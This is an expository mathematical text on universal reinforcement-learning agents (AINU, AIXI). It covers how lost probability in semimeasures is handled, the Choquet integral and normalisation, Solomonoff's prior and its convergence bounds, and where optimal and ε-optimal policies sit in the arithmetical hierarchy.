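A semimeasure ν then stands for a set of probability measures called its core, which contains every probability measure p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for all events A. An event is a set of infinite histories. When ν is applied to an event, a history that stops counts as part of the event only if all its continuations belong to the event. Informally, each measure in the core is one way to distribute the probability that ν loses after a history over the continuations of that history.

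To calculate an expected value from such an incomplete description, they use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a function f that is never negative, the Choquet integral is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

that is, the area under the curve that shows, for each level b, the probability ν gives to f being at least b. (If f can be negative, one adds the integral of ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over all b below 0.) For an ordinary probability measure this is the usual expected value.

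Take the source that loses half of its probability before the first digit, with ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/4, and let f = 0.2 if the first digit is 0 and f = 1 if it is 1. For b up to 0.2, f is at least b for either digit, so ν(f ≥ b) = 1. For b above 0.2 and up to 1, f is at least b only if the digit is 1, so ν(f ≥ b) = 1/4. The integral is therefore 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 1/4 = 0.4. Giving the missing half to the worse digit, 0, yields the same value: 3/4 · 0.2 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.4.

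This agreement holds for any bounded function f and any semimeasure of this kind. The Choquet integral of f equals the smallest expected value of f over all measures in the core, so an agent that maximizes the integral chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value (without the division by Γ) if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. In the worst continuation of a history that stops, every later reward is the lowest possible one, which is 0, so the continuation adds nothing to the sum, and neither does death. Under these conditions, AINU makes the same choices whether we treat the missing probability as death or as ignorance combined with pessimism.

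Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment has no reward of 0. Action 1 gives reward 1. Action 2 ends the environment with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives reward 2. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has recursive value 1, and always taking action 2 has recursive value 2/3, so AINU takes action 1. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than its recursive value. It is 4/3, because it assumes the worst possible continuation after the environment ends, and even that gives reward 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral therefore takes action 2. This is reckless if the ending means the agent's death, but sensible if it only means that the model has run out of predictions, since no possible reward is below 1 and action 2 sometimes earns more.

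The Choquet integral also prevents adding a constant to every reward from changing the agent's choice. If every reward rises by c, so does the lowest one, and the expected value under every measure in the core rises by the same amount. After the rewards are halved and raised by 0.5, the integral assigns the risky lever's lost probability a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 0, so the lever is worth about 0.79 and still beats the safe one.

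Wyeth and Hutter concede that the ignorance reading does not in itself justify pessimism. If the missing probability went to the best continuation, the risky lever would be worth 0.9, and nothing in ν makes 0.59 more accurate than 0.9. The equivalence also holds only for the standard reward sum. Under the death reading, one may want to assign any utility to a history that ends, such as a bonus for finishing a task, and a Choquet integral cannot in general represent such preferences.

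### Normalisation

A third option is to remove the missing probability before the agent plans. Solomonoff's normalization divides the probability of each possible next percept by their sum. If only two percepts are possible and ν gives them probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the normalized probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The result is a measure, so the recursive and iterative values agree, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change which policy is optimal.

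Normalisation can help some agents. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that tries to learn about its environment by seeking percepts it can't predict. It measures an action's unpredictability by the entropy of its outcome, the sum of −p · log₂ p over the percepts. The agent considers two environments equally likely. Action α gives a percept with probability only 0.1, and this percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β gives percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Without normalisation, the entropy is 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. With normalisation, the entropy is 1 for α and 0 for β, so the agent chooses α.

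Normalization removes every danger expressed as missing probability from a reward-maximizing agent's calculations. The normalized risky lever gives a reward of 1 per step forever and has value 0.9. Its value would be the same if the environment survived each step with probability 0.05, or one in a million. If the missing probability did stand for death, a normalized agent would not try to avoid it. When no percept has positive probability, as after action α in Leike and Hutter's first example, normalization divides by zero and leaves the next step undefined.

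Normalisation can also make an environment harder to compute. A normalised environment is a measure, so it is lower semicomputable only if it is computable. Normalisation therefore often takes an environment out of the class on which AINU is defined. For example, the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter consider this acceptable for prediction, because the unnormalised prior's conditional probabilities are also only limit computable and the normalised prior predicts just as well.

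There is no single obvious way to normalize. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 each to an environment that always returns percept 0 and one that returns percept 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns nothing. Normalizing the weighted sum gives percept 1 a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Normalizing each environment first gives it 50 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability and leave the search for a philosophically justified one to future work.

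### What AINU guarantees

With the recursive value, AINU maximizes ν-expected discounted reward after every history, counting every reward that arrives before the environment stops. An agent that maximizes the iterative value may not, as the choice of ε over 1 shows.

The guarantee covers reward but not survival. After the first step, AINU can expect only 19 rewards from the risky lever before the environment stops, but it still pulls the lever. The guarantee also depends on counting the end of the environment as 0, so rescaling the rewards can change AINU's choice. The following values are for the risky lever, before and after all rewards are halved and then raised by 0.5. The safe lever is worth 0.50 before and 0.75 after, whichever definition is used.

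| Definition of value | Original rewards | Rescaled rewards | Lever chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.59 | 0.64 | risky, then safe |
| Iterative | 0 | 0 | safe both times |
| Choquet integral | 0.59 | 0.79 | risky both times |
| Normalized environment | 0.90 | 0.95 | risky both times |

Shifting the rewards can also change which action has the higher iterative value. If we subtract 1 from the original rewards, the safe lever is worth −0.5 while the risky lever's iterative value remains 0, so the agent switches to the risky lever.

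If 0 is the lowest possible reward, someone who rejects the death reading can still treat the recursive value as a lower bound on the expected reward, however the missing probability is filled in. For the risky lever with its original rewards, the true expected reward is between 0.59 and 0.90. AINU chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

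## AIXI: a mixture of every lower semicomputable environment

AIXI plans with ξ, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments, whereas AIMU and AINU each plan with a single environment that someone has to specify in advance. AIXI chooses its actions using AIMU's recursive equation, with ξ in place of μ.

AIXI is any policy that, after every history, takes an action that maximizes value in the environment ξ. AIXI is AINU for ξ, so such a policy exists under the usual assumptions.

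### The weighted sum

Suppose we have a list of all lower semicomputable environments ν. We give each one a weight w(ν) > 0, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and define

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where the sum runs over the whole list. The usual weight is 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints ν's position in the list. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and every additional bit halves the weight. Leike connects this to two old maxims. Ockham's razor prefers simple explanations, and a principle attributed to Epicurus keeps every explanation that fits the facts.

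The weights add up to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another. If a fair coin is tossed for each bit, the tosses begin with a particular program of length K with probability 2^(−K). They can't begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

K(ν) is not computable, but a program can search for shorter and shorter descriptions of ν. Its estimates of ν's weight and probabilities never decrease, so it can approximate the whole sum from below. The mixture ξ is therefore lower semicomputable, so it is on the list and has a positive weight in its own sum.

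Other weights are possible, as long as they are positive and lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. Leike and Hutter use a lemma about mixing mixtures, which implies, for example, that 1 per cent of ξ plus 99 per cent of any environment on the list is also a universal mixture. Every environment has some weight in a universal mixture, but the weights can be very uneven.

### The same mixture from random bits

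The second way to build ξ extends Solomonoff's prior to environments. It uses a universal monotone machine U, which reads its input bits once, in order, and cannot take back what it has printed. U also receives the agent's actions, each one only after it has printed the previous percept, so that no percept can depend on a later action. If the input bits are random, the probability that the output begins with e₁…eₜ is

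ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print these percepts in response to these actions, and |p| is the length of p. Each program counts only up to the last bit that U has read when it prints eₜ. Otherwise we would count a program again with every possible continuation of its input.

To see why this is a mixture, suppose U first reads a code that identifies some machine T and then behaves like T on the rest of the input. Random input bits begin with a given code of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the bits that follow are random input for T. U's output is therefore a mixture of the outputs of all machines T, each with weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that machine's code.

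These machines produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, according to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), except that the empty string always has probability 1 because every output begins with it, while a semimeasure may give it less. Each machine produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure because a program can approximate its output probabilities from below, as with Solomonoff's prior. Conversely, given a program that prints rising estimates of ν(x) for each string x, we can build a machine that sets aside a matching share of its possible inputs for x. If the estimate rises from 1/4 to 3/8, another eighth of the inputs lead to x. The machine never runs out of inputs, because the continuations of a string cannot have more probability than the string itself.

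Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the two definitions of ξ equivalent but not necessarily equal. For a given machine U, the weighted sum and the random-bit construction may assign different probabilities to the same percepts, but the two constructions yield the same class of priors. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) states that, for sequences without actions, every universal machine that receives random bits produces a universal mixture, and every universal mixture is the output distribution of some universal machine. Either construction can therefore produce any prior the other can, but may need a different machine to do so.

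A third definition in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* requires only that a prior be lower semicomputable and never fall below a fixed fraction of any other lower semicomputable semimeasure. This requirement is weaker. For example, a prior that uses a fair coin toss for the first digit and Solomonoff's prior for the rest meets it, but loses no probability at the first digit. A universal mixture always loses some there, because it includes programs that never print anything.

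### The choice of class

AIXI's mixture sums over the lower semicomputable semimeasures because a program can list them and they include every computable measure. Ideally, the sum would cover only the computable measures, but no program can list exactly those, by the diagonal argument about AINU's environments. Leike and Hutter describe the use of semimeasures as "primarily a technical trick", whether one interprets the lost probability as death or in some other way.

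We could define ξ over all machines and then remove the contribution of every program that eventually stops printing. Péter Gács described such a measure mixture for sequences in 1983. However, a program prints forever only if, for every n, it has printed n symbols by some step. This is a Π⁰₂ statement, so no program can settle on the right answer in every case. Leike and Hutter prove that for some reference machines the measure mixture is not even limit computable, whereas Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable for all of them.

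ξ would not be lower semicomputable if the theory required this property of next-percept probabilities instead of whole runs, because a mixture's next-percept probability is a quotient whose denominator is the probability of the history so far. Suppose a program has found a probability of 0.4 for the history and 0.2 for the history followed by percept e, so its estimate for e is 0.5. If it then finds another program that produces the history but not e, the denominator may rise to 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.4. Under this alternative definition, the mixture would therefore lie outside its own class, and results about all environments in the class would no longer cover AIXI.

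AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable as far as anyone knows, and a physical system of finite size and energy holds a finite amount of information. The assumption fails for an environment that contains another AIXI agent, because AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on work that uses a special kind of oracle to extend the class to such environments.

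### Dominance

The terms of the sum are never negative, so ξ is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

This property is called dominance. The factor w(μ) does not depend on the length of the history. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the factor as 2^(−K(μ)) for Solomonoff's prior.

A prior can give every finite string a positive probability without having this property. For a source that prints only 1s, the fair-coin measure gives the first n digits probability 2^(−n), while their true probability is 1. The ratio shrinks to zero as n grows, so no fixed positive factor bounds it from below. The measure's predictions also never improve, because it still gives the next digit probability 1/2 after a million 1s.

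Dominance limits how often a predictor can be wrong. Suppose μ is deterministic with K(μ) = 20, and the predictor always guesses the most probable symbol under its mixture. Whenever it guesses wrong, the true symbol has a conditional probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that probability at or above 2^(−20), so the predictor can make at most 20 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

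### Posterior weights and values

As AIXI receives percepts, the weight of each environment changes by Bayes' rule. After history h, which consists of actions a₁…aₜ and percepts e₁…eₜ, the posterior weight is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

An environment gains weight if it assigned the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. The posterior weights add up to 1, even if the prior weights add up to less.

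For a small example, suppose the agent has only one action and considers three environments:

- A has a 2-bit program and gives reward 1 at every step.
- B has a 3-bit program and gives reward 1 or 0 at every step, each with probability 1/2.
- C has a 4-bit program, gives reward 1 three times and then stops responding.

Their prior weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. After three rewards of 1, we multiply these by 1, 1/8 and 1 and divide by the total, which gives posterior weights of 16/21, 1/21 and 4/21. The mixture now assigns probability 0.79 to a fourth reward of 1 and 0.02 to a reward of 0. The remaining 0.19 is missing because C assigns no probability to any further percept. If a fourth reward of 1 arrives, C's weight falls to 0 and A's rises to 32/33.

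The value of a fixed policy π in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, with the posterior weights:

V^π(h) in ξ = Σ w(ν | h) · [V^π(h) in ν]

This property is called linearity. After the third reward, the values in A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the value in the mixture is 16.5/21, or about 0.79. Linearity holds for a fixed policy but not for the optimal value, because AIXI must choose one policy for all the environments it cannot yet tell apart.

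### Solomonoff's prediction bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his prior learns to predict any computable measure. Let M be the prior, μ a computable measure on binary sequences and x₁x₂… a sequence that μ generates. Write x₍<t₎ for the digits before step t. The expected sum of squared errors in the probability of a 1 is then bounded:

E Σₜ [M(1 | x₍<t₎) − μ(1 | x₍<t₎)]² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

The sum runs over all steps, and the right-hand side is about 0.35 · K(μ). If the shortest description of μ has 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. An error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect fewer than 34,700 such errors over the infinite sequence.

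At each step, the proof takes the logarithm of the true probability of the digit that appears, divided by its probability under M. Over the first n steps, these logarithms sum to ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₙ)), which is at most K(μ) · ln 2 because M dominates μ. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error at each step is at most half the expected logarithm at that step. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

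Leike derives a similar bound on the number of wrong guesses from Hutter's work. If a predictor that uses μ makes E errors in expectation, one that uses M makes at most about 1.4 · K(μ) + √(5.5 · K(μ) · E) more. With K(μ) = 100 and E = 10,000, that is at most about 2,500 extra errors, or 25 per cent. With E = 1,000,000, it is about 24,000, or 2.4 per cent. The square root comes from cases in which the true probabilities are close to 1/2 and a tiny error can reverse the guess. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the two predictors disagree only while M's estimate is on the wrong side of 1/2. With K(μ) = 100, the expected number of extra errors then stays below 700, however many times the coin is tossed.

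Neither bound determines when the errors will occur. Leike notes that learning is slow as well as fast, because there is no computable rate at which M is guaranteed to approach certainty about the next digit of a computable sequence. One reason is that a short program can print the correct digits up to step 10¹⁰⁰ and the wrong digit there. M must assign some probability to this program until that step. Only finitely many steps have descriptions of a given length, so the probability reserved for such errors shrinks to zero, but more slowly than any computable function that does so.

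The choice of reference machine changes K(μ), and therefore the bounds, by at most a constant that does not depend on μ. The constant may be very large, but the predictions still converge.

### On-policy convergence

Prediction is easier than action partly because a wrong guess about the next digit doesn't affect the sequence, and the predictor always sees the correct digit afterwards. An agent's actions determine which percepts it receives, so it only gets evidence about the results of actions it takes.

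For a fixed policy π, the environment and the policy together give probabilities for whole histories. The action probabilities are the same whether we use ξ or the true environment μ, so dominance carries over to histories. This leads to the on-policy convergence theorem, which Hutter proved in a weaker form and Leike in the following one. If μ is a computable measure and the agent follows π, then

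[V^π(h) in ξ] − [V^π(h) in μ] → 0

with probability 1 as the history h grows. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value.

The proof follows the ratio R(h) of the probability of h under μ to its probability under ξ. By dominance, R(h) is never above 1/w(μ). The expected next value of R under ξ equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a bounded martingale converges with probability 1, so R converges with probability 1 under ξ. By dominance, any event with probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 under μ, so R also converges with probability 1 in the true environment.

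Under μ, the limit is also above 0 with probability 1. At any given step, the histories with R below a small δ have total probability less than δ under μ, because each is less than δ times as probable under μ as under ξ.

As R converges to a positive number, later percepts change it less and less. The factor by which R changes over a stretch of future percepts is the ratio of the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to that stretch, so their predictions get closer and closer. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins made this argument precise in 1962 and showed that the total variation distance between the two predictions of the whole future goes to zero. A policy's values under μ and ξ differ by at most this distance, so the difference between them goes to zero too.

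The convergence covers the whole infinite future, not just the next few percepts. Leike illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true in a computable world, such a learner becomes certain of it in the limit, even though it has only ever seen finitely many ravens. Because the convergence extends over the whole future, the theorem holds for any discount function, even one whose effective horizon keeps growing. Leike's version for learners whose predictions converge only for the near future requires a bounded effective horizon.

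The result is weaker for environments outside the class. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability r, for some incomputable r. Solomonoff's prior gives probability 0 to the event that the share of heads approaches exactly r, so its predictions about the infinite future never become correct. Its predictions of the next toss still become accurate, except in a vanishing fraction of steps, because the prior includes coins with rational probabilities arbitrarily close to r.

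### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns only the policy that the agent follows. AIXI may learn the exact value of its own policy and never discover that another policy is better. An example with two levers shows this.

Let γ = 0.9. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull and leaves the agent free to switch later. A pull of the risky lever is final. The agent considers two hypotheses:

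- The risky lever pays: it gives 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The program has 3 bits.
- The risky lever never pays: it gives 0 forever. The program has 2 bits.

The prior weights are 1/8 and 1/4, so the relative weights are 1/3 and 2/3. By linearity, the risky lever is worth 1/3 · 0.9 + 2/3 · 0 = 0.3. The agent pulls the safe lever, which is worth 0.5. Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to the reward of 0.5, so observing it leaves the weights unchanged. The agent therefore faces the same choice with the same weights at every later step, and it always pulls the safe lever. The theorem guarantees that the agent's estimate of its own value is right in the long run, and here it is exactly right from the first step. But if the risky lever does give 0.9, AIMU would pull it and get that reward.

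Swapping the two program lengths reverses the choice. The risky lever is then worth 2/3 · 0.9 = 0.6, and the agent pulls it. If the lever never gives a positive reward, the agent learns this from the second reward of 0, and its estimate of its own value correctly falls to 0. But by then it can no longer go back to the safe lever.

| Shorter program | Truth | Agent's choice | Value to the agent | AIMU's value |
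|---|---|---|---|---|
| never pays | pays | safe | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| never pays | never pays | safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pays | pays | risky | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pays | never pays | risky | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent in this example considers only two environments, whereas AIXI considers every lower semicomputable one, but the lemma about mixing mixtures shows that this makes no essential difference. A universal mixture can give 99 per cent of its weight to the two lever hypotheses, in the proportion 1 to 2, and 1 per cent to an ordinary ξ. Even if everything in ξ favoured the risky lever, that lever would be worth at most 0.99 · 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.307, while the safe lever is worth at least 0.99 · 0.5 = 0.495. Each reward of 0.5 confirms the two lever hypotheses at least as strongly as it confirms ξ, so their combined share never falls below 99 per cent, and an AIXI agent with this prior pulls the safe lever forever.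 Leike and Hutter use the same lemma to construct far more harmful priors.

Making the pull final simplifies the example, but the problem does not depend on it. Suppose the agent can return to the safe lever after testing the risky one. A test takes two pulls, so if the risky lever never pays, the agent gets 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.405. With relative weights of 1/3 on the lever paying and 2/3 on it never paying, testing is worth 1/3 · 0.9 + 2/3 · 0.405 = 0.57. This is more than 0.5, so the agent tests the lever and learns whether it pays.

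If the program for "pays" has 4 bits instead of 3, its relative weight is 1/5 and testing is worth 0.504, so the agent still tests the lever. With 5 bits, the relative weight is 1/9 and testing is worth only 0.46, so the agent never pulls the risky lever, even if it pays. An agent with an added exploration rule would test it anyway, and would lose some reward whenever the lever turned out to be worthless.

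## How far each agent is from computable

No program can achieve exact optimality for any of the three agents, but some are further from computable than others. Leike and Hutter located each agent in the arithmetical hierarchy. In their results below, agents marked "iterative" maximize the iterative value, and the others maximize the recursive value.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
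|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| AINU | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard for some ν | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard for some ν |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard for some reference machine | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard for some reference machine |
| Iterative AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| Iterative AINU | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard for some ν | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard for some ν |
| Iterative AIXI | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard for some reference machine | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard for some reference machine |

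The Δ entries are upper bounds, meaning that some policy of the required quality is no harder than the level listed. The hardness entries are lower bounds. A Δ⁰₂ policy is limit computable, and a Δ⁰₃ policy is limit computable with an oracle for the halting problem.

Leike and Hutter apply the hierarchy to a policy by turning the policy into yes-or-no questions of the form "does the policy take action a after history h?" If the answer is no, the policy takes one of the finitely many other actions, so proving that it takes another action also proves that it doesn't take a. A policy in Σ⁰ₙ or Π⁰ₙ is therefore also in Δ⁰ₙ.

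If the lifetime is finite, only finitely many histories matter, so there is a program that lists the best action for each one, even if nobody can find it. In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input and ask for one program that handles all lifetimes. For the recursive value, the bounds are then the same as in the table.

### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI learns with an interactive version of Solomonoff's prior, so some of the difficulty of computing it already arises in prediction. Leike and Hutter classified four versions of the prior in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). One of these, the measure mixture, leaves out every program that eventually stops printing.

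| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next digits |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| Normalized prior | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |
| Normalized measure mixture | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |

The lower bounds in the last two rows hold for specially built reference machines. Whether they hold for all machines is an open question.

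Leike credits Tom Sterkenburg with a short proof that the prior's predictions are not lower semicomputable. If they were, we could build a computable sequence by repeating two steps forever. First we search for a continuation after which the estimate for the digit 0 rises above 1/2, and append it. Then we append a 1. The search always succeeds, because a long enough run of 0s makes another 0 very probable. Since the sequence is computable, the prior's probability for the correct next digit must approach 1. But infinitely often the next digit is a 1 to which the prior gave less than 1/2, which is a contradiction.

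The proof for the measure mixture uses a cancelling trick that reappears in the proof for AIXI. For each number n, let pₙ be a program that prints n+1 ones and a zero. It then runs program n on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, and prints another zero each time program n halts. The program pₙ prints forever exactly if program n halts on every input, which is a Π⁰₂ question.

Leike and Hutter build a machine that runs pₙ when it reads a certain code of n+2 bits. On half of its other inputs, the machine behaves like an ordinary universal machine, and on the other half it does the same but inverts every digit it prints. The two halves contribute equally to the probabilities of the string of n+1 ones and a zero and of its inverse, n+1 zeros and a one, so any difference between these probabilities comes from pₙ. In the measure mixture, the difference is 2^(−n−2) if program n halts on every input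 and 0 otherwise. If the measure mixture were limit computable, a program could determine in the limit whether program n halts on every input, which no program can do.

### Upper bounds for AIMU

Suppose a program has to calculate AIMU's value to within 0.01 when γ = 0.9. The effective horizon is then 44 steps, and the program can ignore all later rewards. This leaves a finite expectimax calculation with probabilities that the program can approximate to any accuracy. Leike and Hutter reserve half of the tolerance for errors in these approximations, which extends the calculation to 51 steps. The program also needs the remaining weight Γ(t), which is easy to calculate for geometric discounting.

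The value is thus computable, but the best action may not be. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, a program can check that their values agree to 10 decimals, then to 100, but may never be able to rule out a difference further along. A limit computable policy avoids this problem by guessing the first action and switching only if the error bounds show that the second is better, so it changes its guess at most once. In a tie it stays with the first action, which is optimal, although the computation never confirms the tie.

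Ties also affect the definitions. If a computable number f(x) equals q exactly, there may be no finite calculation that shows it doesn't exceed q, so the question "is f(x) greater than q?" is not always Δ⁰₁. Leike and Hutter note that their results also hold under a slightly different definition of computability.

In some computable environments, no way of breaking ties makes an exactly optimal policy computable. The following environment is an example. The first observations are random bits, which continue until the first zero. Call n ones followed by a zero the signal n. After signal n, α and β each give reward 1 forever with probability 1/2 and reward 0 forever otherwise, unless program n halts on input n with output 0 or 1. If it does so after s steps, the probability of reward 1 rises by 2^(−s−1) for α if the output is 0, and for β if the output is 1. This is a computable measure, because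 running program n for k steps gives the probabilities to within 2^(−k−1).

Suppose an optimal policy for this environment were computable. Then some program d, when run on its own number, could compute the policy's action after the signal d and output 1 if the action is α and 0 if it is β. An output of 1 makes β the better action and an output of 0 makes α the better action, so the policy chooses the worse action in either case. Therefore no optimal policy for this environment is computable, however it breaks ties.

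### Upper bounds for AINU and AIXI

For AINU, cutting the calculation off at the effective horizon is not enough, because the probabilities have no known error bounds. Leike and Hutter write the optimal value as a quotient:

V*(h) = N(h) / (ν(h) · Γ(t))

where ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h, given its actions, and N(h) is the limit, as m grows, of

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γ(t)rₜ · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) + … + γ(m)rₘ · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)]

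Because rewards are never negative, this expression cannot fall when m or any probability estimate increases. A program can therefore approximate both N(h) and the denominator from below, so the quotient is limit computable. This holds for every AINU, including AIXI.

When the agent compares two actions after the same history, the denominator is the same for both, so only the numerators matter. But the numerators are still hard to compare because both are approximated from below. The estimate for α may lead at first, then fall behind the estimate for β, then lead again. The lead changes only finitely often if the true values differ, but it may keep changing forever if they are equal, so a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one.

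Breaking ties therefore puts an exactly optimal policy one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the optimal value. Leike and Hutter show that if the optimal value is Δ⁰ₙ-computable, some optimal policy is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. They rank the actions in a fixed order of preference, and the policy takes action a if a is strictly better than every action ranked above it and at least as good as every action ranked below it. "Strictly better" is a Σ⁰ₙ statement and "at least as good" is a Π⁰ₙ statement, so their conjunction is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. This gives a Δ⁰₂ policy for AIMU, where n is 1, and a Δ⁰₃ policy for AINU, where n is 2.

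A program that only has to find an action within δ of the best does not need to detect ties. It can keep its current action until the estimate for another action leads by more than δ/2. Once all estimates are within δ/8 of their limits, every further switch improves the true value by more than δ/4, so the switching eventually stops. The final action is then less than δ below the best. Leike and Hutter get the same result by rounding values to a grid, and conclude that ε-optimal AINU is limit computable.

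### How small errors add up

That last step has a gap. The published proof lets the policy take any action within a fixed tolerance ε of the best at each time step. But ε-optimality limits the loss from the whole policy, and small losses at many time steps can add up to more than ε.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, one lever gives a reward of 0.5, another gives 0.4, and the agent can always switch. The next reward has weight 0.1, so the agent loses 0.01 by pulling the worse lever once. A program that is allowed to lose 0.01 at each step could pull that lever forever, and would then lose 0.1 in total.

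With geometric discounting, we can repair this by multiplying the tolerance by 1−γ. But if the weights fall as 1/t², no fixed tolerance is small enough, because the reward at step t has less than 1/t of the remaining weight. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. From step 100 onwards, pulling the second lever once lowers the value by less than 0.01, so a program with a tolerance of 0.01 could pull it at every step from then on and get no reward.

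A tolerance that shrinks over time solves the problem for every discount function. If the policy loses less than ε · 2⁻ᵗ at step t, its total loss from any history onwards is less than ε, because

ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε

and discounting can only reduce the later terms. The program needs more accurate estimates at later steps, but it can calculate how accurate they have to be, so the theorem and its place in the hierarchy stand. Leike and Hutter themselves remark that ε may shrink to zero at any computable rate without affecting their results.

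### Why no AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter prove that an exactly optimal policy for AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the prior. They construct an environment that rewards the agent only when it deviates from AIXI's policy.

Suppose some optimal policy π for ξ were computable. Let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows π, and reward 1 forever once it deviates. Since π is computable, μ is too, and it therefore has positive weight w(μ) in the mixture.

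Now let π act in μ, where it receives only zeros. By the on-policy convergence theorem, its value in ξ approaches its value in μ, which is 0, so at some point its value in ξ falls below w(μ). A policy that takes a different action at this point would have value 1 in μ. Since μ is deterministic and consistent with every percept so far, its posterior weight is at least w(μ). By linearity, the different action therefore has value at least w(μ) in ξ, which is more than the value of π in ξ. So π is not optimal, contrary to the assumption.

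If μ had a program of 1,000 bits, AIXI would have to try something else by the time its expected reward fell below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A computable policy never does so in μ, however long it runs. This contradiction does not arise for the actual AIXI, because an environment that rewards departures from an incomputable policy need not be in AIXI's class.

The same proof excludes computable policies that are only approximately optimal if their tolerance shrinks to zero over time. The value of such a policy and the optimal value in ξ would both have to approach 0 in μ, but the optimal value never falls below w(μ). With a fixed tolerance ε, the proof excludes a computable policy only if ε is smaller than w(μ). Since μ contains the policy's program, a longer program generally makes w(μ) smaller, so the proof may not exclude the policy for a given ε.

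### An environment that makes AINU hard

Leike and Hutter show that AINU can be Π⁰₂-hard by constructing a single environment in which the agent's choices answer all questions of a Π⁰₂ problem, such as whether a given program halts on every input.

As before, random observations give the agent a signal n. Action β then gives reward 1 forever. The result of action α depends on a hidden number i, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. Action α also gives reward 1 forever if program n halts on input i; otherwise, the environment stops responding. A program can approximate all these probabilities from below by running program n on more and more inputs for longer and longer.

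Action β has value 1, and the value of action α is the total probability of the inputs on which program n halts. If n halts on every input, α also has value 1 and the actions tie. If n doesn't halt on some input, say i = 9, α has value at most 1 − 1/1024 and β is the only optimal action. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α therefore takes α if and only if n halts on every input, which no limit computable policy can do.

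The theorem depends on breaking ties in favor of α, although Leike and Hutter describe the choice of tie-breaking rule for AINU as arbitrary. A policy that always takes β after the signal is also optimal, and it is computable.

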